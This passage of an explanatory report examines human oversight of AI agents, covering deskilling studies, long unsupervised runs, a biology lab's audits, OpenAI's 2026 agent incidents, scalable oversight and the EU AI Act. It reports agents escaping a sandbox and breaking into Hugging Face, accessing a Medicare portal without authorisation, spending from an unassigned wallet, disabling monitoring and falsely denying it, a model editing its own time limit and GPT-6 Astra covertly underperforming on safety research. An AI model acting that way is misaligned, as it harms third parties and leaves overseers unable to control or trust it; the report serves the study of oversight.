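These objections undermine the study's case against the effect, but they do not show that the effect exists in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in 2018 that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks do not carry over. Professional crews train for failures, work in teams and know their plant, and any of these might protect them from the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces.

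The two sides may partly be describing different events. More automation can help people deal with a fault in the plant and still leave them worse off when the automation itself fails. Someone overseeing an AI agent mostly has to worry about failures of the automation, because the agent is what is most likely to fail.

### Measured loss of skill

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show that people lose track of a task, but it is too short to show that they lose the ability to do it. One of the few measurements of lost skill at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021. The aid marks suspicious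 patches on the video while the doctor works.

Once doctors had the AI aid, they used it in some colonoscopies but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the aid's introduction with the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, with a margin of error from about 16 to 105. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

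The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382 with and without AI, up from 795), so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the AI's marks on the screen. That habit would also lead them to miss adenomas when working without AI, but it might be faster to drop than a lost skill would be to relearn.

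The best-controlled evidence on programmers concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

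Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may have differed from the others to begin with. The trial lasted about an hour and measured skills that were new to the participants, so it does not show that experienced programmers forget anything. But it suggests how a team could end up with nobody able to replace its experienced reviewers.

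### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that critical judgement depends on looking for evidence, doubting and comparing, and that people who delegate to an agent do less of all three. These people start to rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, and become less engaged with the code they are supposed to review. Overseers' judgement gets worse while agents become capable of work that is harder to judge.

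Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, so a careless approval can shape the next version of an agent, which did not happen in the plants Bainbridge described. Suppose an agent can write detailed plans that include its doubts, or smooth plans that are easy to skim. The detailed plans are right 90% of the time and the smooth ones 80%. A careful reviewer approves each kind as often as it is right, so training on those approvals favours the detailed plans. A hurried reviewer approves 85% of the detailed plans, because the doubts are off-putting, and 97% of the smooth ones. Training on those approvals favours the smooth plans, which give the next reviewer even less to examine. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that could predict which parts of its work the overseer won't inspect might also learn to confine its failures to those parts.

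The evidence varies a great deal from step to step. Laboratory experiments support the claim that people take over badly after watching a machine, at least when they are novices doing fairly simple tasks. The colonoscopy study gives some evidence that professionals who get used to help do a task less well without it. Neither the novices nor the doctors were overseeing an AI agent, and the doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, with an aid.

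Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less brain activity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of it, as happens with anyone who uses a calculator, so it does not measure lost ability. The study also looked at essay writing rather than oversight.

The evidence on people who oversee agents comes largely from developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration, and from research into the shortcuts developers take. It shows poor oversight, which could come from fatigue, a bad interface or a lack of interest. Showing that oversight itself causes a decline in understanding and skill would require following people for months. Researchers could plant errors in an agent's work, record how many each person catches when rested, and compare people who mainly oversee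 with similar people who still do the work by hand. Anthropic's test with planted commands came close to this method, but it measured changes within a session, which are more likely to be due to tiredness.

The training loop is the most speculative part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and support it with findings that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. A company could break the loop by not treating approvals as proof of success. Their broad conclusion is plausible, and Bainbridge's reasoning about lost practice applies to agents almost unchanged. But "degrades" describes a measured decline, and most measurements so far come from other kinds of work.

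### Learning to direct machines

Overseers may also be replacing old skills with new ones. Few programmers can write the numeric instructions that a processor executes, and this has not made software worse, because the programs that produce those instructions are very reliable. On this view, people who work with agents will stop practising skills they no longer need and get better at setting goals, dividing up work and noticing when a machine is not doing what they meant.

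Mitchell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize while keeping track of a plan in progress. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough, since agents keep changing. The difference between evaluating results and following a plan may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose training and changes to the design of agents, which would make little sense if overseers could not improve.

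Directing machines is a skill. Sumner relied on it throughout the translation of Bun, and the social media creators whom Stief and colleagues interviewed had to learn it. But Sumner already knew Bun thoroughly because he had created it, and in Anthropic's Claude Code data, people with a working knowledge of the subject got much better results than novices. If directing machines depends on knowledge that people gained by doing the work, it cannot fully replace doing the work, at least for people who don't yet have that knowledge.

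Whether the exchange is good also depends on whether anyone will ever have to take over. Nobody needs to be able to add long columns of figures by hand if a second calculator is always available. But if Bun's team lost its AI tools, or the tools kept failing to fix some fault, the team would have to repair a million lines of code that people directed but mostly did not write. Its present members at least know the old program, which they built largely by hand. A programmer who joins next year may know only how to direct the tools, like the later generation of operators Bainbridge worried about.

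## Long unsupervised runs and work that overseers cannot judge

A programmer who knows a project well can still lose track of an agent that works on it for an hour between reports. By then the agent may have taken hundreds of steps, and the programmer sees mostly the outcome of the last few. Longer runs give an overseer fewer chances to step in and more steps to reconstruct afterwards. Agents also increasingly produce work that their overseers could not have done themselves and may be unable to judge.

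### What a long run changes

Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 100 steps, and the mistake is equally likely to occur at any step. If a person checks the work after every 10 steps, the agent takes an average of 4.5 more steps after the mistake before the next check. If the person checks only at the end, the average is 49.5, and all of those steps may build on the mistake.

Small error rates also compound over long runs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without a mistake in about 90% of attempts, but 100 steps in only 37%. If a person catches every mistake and sends the agent back to the last check, the agent needs about 111 steps on average to finish a 100-step task with a check every 10 steps, and about 273 with a single check at the end. A person who reads every step therefore has more than twice as much to read with the single check. Most people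 will look only at the final result, which is quicker but may not show how the agent got there.

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* gives an example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system meant to automate scientific research. The testers set a time limit for each experiment. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Someone who read only the results would have seen a finished experiment and no sign of the edit.

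Overseers have even more to reconstruct when several agents work together. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents with separate jobs such as writing code and browsing the web. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The group can also fail when each agent does its own job correctly, for example because one agent passes on incomplete information.

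Outside software, the final result may also be hard to check. Reid and colleagues give legal work and long-range plans as examples. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Long-range plans have no known best answer to compare them with, and an early error affects every later step.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how long people let agents work. The company timed each *turn* in Claude Code, the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

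The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users' increasing trust and more ambitious tasks. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, but it shows that long unsupervised runs were still a small part of the tool's use.

Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
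|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, newer users have fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users have about 750. Anthropic interprets the row to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It could also mean that they have stopped checking.

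The interruptions are evidence against the second reading, because a person who has walked away from the screen cannot interrupt the agent. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But many interruptions had little to do with catching a dangerous action. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

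The interruption rate can also rise without any change in how closely people supervise. A user who objects to something in 10 turns out of 100 might, with approval prompts, refuse a request in 5 of those turns and interrupt the other 5. Without prompts, the same user could object only by interrupting, so they would interrupt all 10. Anthropic acknowledges part of this, noting that people who approve each action rarely need to interrupt.

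Experienced users may also differ from other users in more than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. Such users probably attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More interruptions therefore do not always mean better supervision or better results.

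The data suggest only that experienced users check fewer actions before they happen and that at least some of them are still watching. The figures don't show whether these users catch a larger share of problems, because Anthropic did not know which turns needed stopping. Checking fewer actions in advance matters little when users can undo a mistake, but an interruption may come too late to prevent an irreversible one. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million.

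People were also less involved in harder work, taking some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. On complex tasks, step-by-step approval takes longer and the agent's own questions matter more. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps only if the agent can tell when it needs help, as a Waymo car must.

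Anthropic's newer study of expertise in Claude Code sessions, which runs to April 2026, also reports that people used the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. In June, a quarter of sessions started without permission checks. That share lies between the two figures in the table, but Anthropic may have counted sessions differently, so it does not establish a trend. The automated reviewer is now on by default for many customers, so sessions without prompts may still be checked.

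### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Usage figures don't measure what overseers understand of an agent's work. Passi and Singh studied this by observing a team of biologists and computer scientists testing agents on ordinary tasks in computational biology. Their account, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes three ways of overseeing an agent. People can audit its work afterwards, monitor it live, or steer it by setting instructions and limits before it starts.

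In the team's most striking audit, the agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and off. Researchers had filmed the flies under both conditions, and tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, and the team at first believed it had succeeded.

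The agent had actually measured only one fly and used it to represent the whole group. If three flies average 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, the group average is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly also gets 10. The laboratory's fly also happened to be close to the average, but on another recording the shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

The audit worked because the team examined the agent's procedure as well as its output. Most users would have checked only the output, and those who went further would have faced records like Magentic-One's. According to Passi and Singh, asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining its procedure, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

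In another task, the agent had to decide for each frame whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging. The lead researcher could check the results quickly on a graph with one line for each front leg. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, a person can see at a glance that something has gone wrong, without reading any code.

But the same graph can fail to reveal a different error. The programming language Python starts counting at 0, and MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, starts at 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the neighbouring frame, yet the code runs and the lines still alternate. Other errors would need other checks, and an overseer has to know in advance which errors to look for.

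Passi and Singh present this as a case of live monitoring, though the team usually ran the agents first and examined the records later. The case shows what a live overseer would look for, but not how well a person would do it while the agent kept running.

To steer the agent, the supervisor had to decide how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success would prove little. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made the run more expensive.

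Outside a test, there is no harm in giving the agent the solution, but someone has to write it down, so steering works best against mistakes the overseer has seen before. A scientist could have prevented the fruit fly error by telling the agent to calculate a separate average for each fly, but few would think to say so before seeing an agent do it differently.

The evidence comes from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not count how often each failure occurred. The team also had advantages that most overseers lack: it had set the tasks itself, knew roughly what the answers should be, and had time to go through the records. People who use agents to find out something new have no known answer to check the results against.

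### How late overseers learned what their agents had done

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long a company can take to learn what its own agents have done. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table lists when the agents acted and when people found out.

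| Incident | Agents acted | OpenAI found out | The public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (from Hugging Face), 21 July (from OpenAI) |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | October |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dates the start to 9 July, which would make the delay 11 days. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. It made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials,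 according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route.

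The staff on call had a warning, the authority to stop the run, and two weeks to do so before the break-in began. They mainly lacked an understanding of how serious the activity was. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for such incidents did not know how much the agents were communicating with one another.

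Even after an overseer suspects something, reading the record takes time. Fortune reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. A person who spent five seconds on each would need more than 24 hours to read them all.

The delay in the Medicare case was much longer. The access took place on 18 June in US time, or 19 June in Australia. Government documents released in November show that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, up to 55 days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, another 29 days later, and officials saw the email the next day. The public learned of the access two weeks after that, 98 days after it happened.

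Only the first of these delays reflects how well OpenAI could see what its agents were doing, because the next one came after the company already knew. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notification, but also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, but an overseer who relies on victims to raise the alarm won't learn of a breach that the victim has also missed.

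Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The 19 include the payment in the table, which a model made during a test from a wallet its testers had not given it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California alleges 80 incidents in a lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These totals count different things, so they don't contradict one another.

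More recent incidents came to light faster. OpenAI says that on 3 October an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. OpenAI disclosed this the same month, along with a case in which an agent removed a monitoring connection and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI has extended its monitoring since the summer, which may have helped.

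However, any October incident that the company disclosed in October must have a short delay. If other October incidents take as long to find as the Medicare access did, they will not appear on the list until December. The long summer delays may partly reflect a search that began only after the Hugging Face attack. Incidents that nobody finds have no measured delay, so the known cases make oversight look quicker than it was.

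Most of the dates come from OpenAI, which reports these cases under a voluntary scheme it set out in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face attack. But Redwood Research, one of the groups involved, says they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task.

### When the overseer cannot recognize a bad result

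OpenAI's staff could understand the July intrusion once they had investigated it, but overseers may be unable to judge some work however long they examine it. This *judgment gap* arises when the machine is better at a task than the person judging it, so the person may mistake a bad result for a good one, or the reverse.

Some results, such as a completed sudoku, are easy to check however capable the machine is. But a weak chess player who sees a strong program give up a piece cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder without seeing the rest of the game. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy was good, and even then other causes may explain the outcome.

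A capable machine also makes it harder for overseers to trust their own objections. The table shows this for an overseer who correctly judges 80% of good results and 80% of bad ones. Each row covers 100 results from a machine of a different quality.

| Good results from the machine | Good results rejected | Bad results rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
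| 95 | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| 99 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 4% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row, but with the best machine, 24 out of 25 objections are mistaken. An overseer who learns this will sensibly object less often, and will then let through more of the remaining bad results. In practice the outcome could be worse, because a better machine's mistakes may be subtler, and the overseer would then catch fewer than 80% of them.

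A machine that does less than it could is especially hard to judge, because the overseer has to know what it is capable of. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, was adding needless preliminary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the tasks were presented as safety research, and 16% when they were presented as work on improving AI capabilities.

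A person who saw one of the weaker results would have had no reason to suspect that the model was holding back, since a hard task can lead to equally poor work. OpenAI needed the comparison to measure the difference, and its automated monitors had not flagged most of the original sessions. The cause is uncertain. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but did not openly refuse them.

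### Using AI to judge AI

People who cannot judge a machine's work alone may be able to judge it with help from other machines. This approach, called *scalable oversight*, is meant to let supervision keep up as AI systems become more capable. For example, one model might look for faults in another's code, or two models might argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them.

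AI help can clearly work when the danger is easy to recognize. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, any of the testers could have recognized the danger by reading carefully, and the automated reviewer made up for their lack of attention. It is less certain that AI help can make up for a lack of ability.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated this as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system. They used Elo ratings, the scoring system from chess, in which the weaker player's expected score is

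1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. Equal players each expect to score 50%. A player 200 points behind expects 24%, and one 400 points behind expects 9%.

In their experiments, AI models played the part of overseer or opponent in four games. A model's general capability does not translate directly into skill at overseeing, so Engels and colleagues estimated the relation separately for each game. They then calculated how well oversight would work if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which would in turn become the trusted overseer of the next. When the final system was 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was

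| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about detecting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. The differences between games suggest that how an organization sets up oversight matters a great deal, since the same gap in capability can handicap overseers much more in one arrangement than in another. But these are games with clear winners, and the rates for the chain of overseers come from a model fitted to the results. The findings are better evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in a real company.

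The AI judge can also make mistakes that nobody notices. In one incident Forlini describes, an agent bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading the task marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag what the agent had done. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

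A grader's mistakes can last beyond a single run because developers use grades to train models. If a scoring program gives full marks to an agent that cheated, training makes cheating more likely next time. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argues that this may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about careless human approvals, but an automated grader can repeat its mistake across a whole training run before anyone looks.

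Overseers can also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In the cryptocurrency case, the model's written reasoning considered whether it had permission to use the wallet, then concluded that it could go ahead. A monitor reading that text in June might have caught the payment three months earlier. This method depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI says its later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

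People can test an AI judge on work whose quality they already know, as the biology team did with its agents. This can rule out a bad judge, but one that passes may still be unreliable on harder work, where nobody knows the right answer.

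## Responsibility, authority and the law

An overseer who notices a problem in time and understands it may still let it happen. The overseer needs both the authority to act and a reason to, and their personal reasons can differ from the organization's.

Suppose a machine raises 20 alarms a year, of which one is real. An unnecessary stop costs the company $10,000, and a missed fault costs $1 million. Stopping at every alarm wastes $190,000 a year but saves $1 million, so the company is better off if the operator stops every time. But the operator has a daily production target, and 19 of the 20 stops will look like mistakes. If a manager complains about each unnecessary stop, the operator will start waiting for more evidence, and it may then be too late to prevent the real fault.

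Production pressure also affects people who review documents. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. One senior manager told them of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Tate and Yang write that reviewers who can't keep up with AI-generated documents sometimes "let it go", and that the overload leads to burnout and high turnover. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that whoever sets the headcount largely determines how much checking gets done.

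### When officials overrule an algorithm

Many government offices use software to recommend decisions but leave the final decision to an official. In Poland, software used from 2014 sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The low rate alone is weak evidence that oversight failed, since the software may often have been right. But the reported reasons for leaving categories unchanged included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, which are unrelated to whether a category was right.

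Judges in the United States have more independence, but most do not use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information it lacked.

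Fussey and Murray (2019) watched London police test facial recognition in public places. The software produced 42 matches that officers could assess. The officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. Their judgement may have removed some false matches, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person.

More encouraging evidence comes from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

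An official's power to overrule a machine seems most useful when the official has information the machine didn't use. The Allegheny staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and the best judges also had evidence that did not come from the algorithm. A police officer comparing two faces has little to go on except the pictures the software used.

### The Tempe crash

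On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last few seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

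| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
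| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to the driver | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions. Without that record, it could not calculate where she was heading and usually treated her as stationary. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

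Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. It relied on the safety driver to step in during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a crash. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react.

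An attentive driver would not have needed the alarm, since the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

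The report also criticizes Uber for removing other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving. The two radar systems could interfere with each other, and the braking system had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

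About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining driver had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road, and had no colleague in the car to object if they used a phone. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. From those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of the driver in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

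The NTSB does not assign legal liability. That was up to prosecutors, who announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organization behind it. A *moral crumple zone* forms when people hold an operator responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator had only limited control over. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator is the person closest to the accident.

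Elish opens with the Tempe crash, but her first detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the relevant water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water in the system. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

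Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make the critical mistake with the pumps, but other people had made that mistake likely. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring clog in the pipes but chose not to shut down the reactor, and they told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish adds that management regarded safety rules as empty bureaucracy, which may have discouraged worried operators from speaking up.

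The Tempe crash fits the concept less neatly. The safety driver had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them, and she broke a rule that she knew. But she had no control over the size of the crew, the Volvo's brakes, the delay in Uber's software or the supervisors who did not watch the recordings. She can deserve blame for watching television while Uber deserves blame for relying on one bored person to stay alert, but the criminal case dealt only with her part.

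Who takes the blame also affects how much a company spends on safety. If the law punishes only the driver, the company saves the wages of a second driver and avoids part of the cost when the first one fails. After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also let any employee in the division request a halt to testing over a safety concern, which none of its written policies had clearly allowed before.

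### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists what an overseer must be able to do, where appropriate and proportionate, and matches each item to the needs from earlier sections.

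| What the overseer must be able to do | Need |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect faults and unexpected results | Understanding |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Attention |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| Choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Authority |

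The list omits the time overseers have for each decision. A right to override a hiring program is little use to someone who must process 200 applications an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that oversight at this speed is not effective, but the text sets no minimum time. The provision on automation bias is also weak, because instructions and training have done little to prevent this bias in experiments. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that such frameworks specify what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

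The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organization that uses it. The provider must build in the controls and identify any oversight measures that the deployer should carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions and monitor the system. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider. In the hiring example, the provider supplies the button that overrules the program, but the employer chooses who may press it and how many applications that person gets, so oversight can be poor even when the system is well designed.

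The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. Separate checks are essential because if each person independently catches 70% of false matches, only 9% get past both. If the second person always copies the first, 30% get through, the same as with one person. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or deportation.

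None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Rules for weapons and for firing workers

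The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, uses much looser wording. It says autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander might choose the area, time and type of target, then launch a weapon that selects individual targets by itself. People would be out of the loop for each strike, but the department could still regard the commander's earlier judgement as appropriate. The directive also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use.

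Campaigners at the United Nations have asked for more than human judgment. The British organization Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and many governments have since adopted it. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect an attack after it begins, whereas a person may exercise "judgment" only until the launch. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and governments have not agreed on what it requires.

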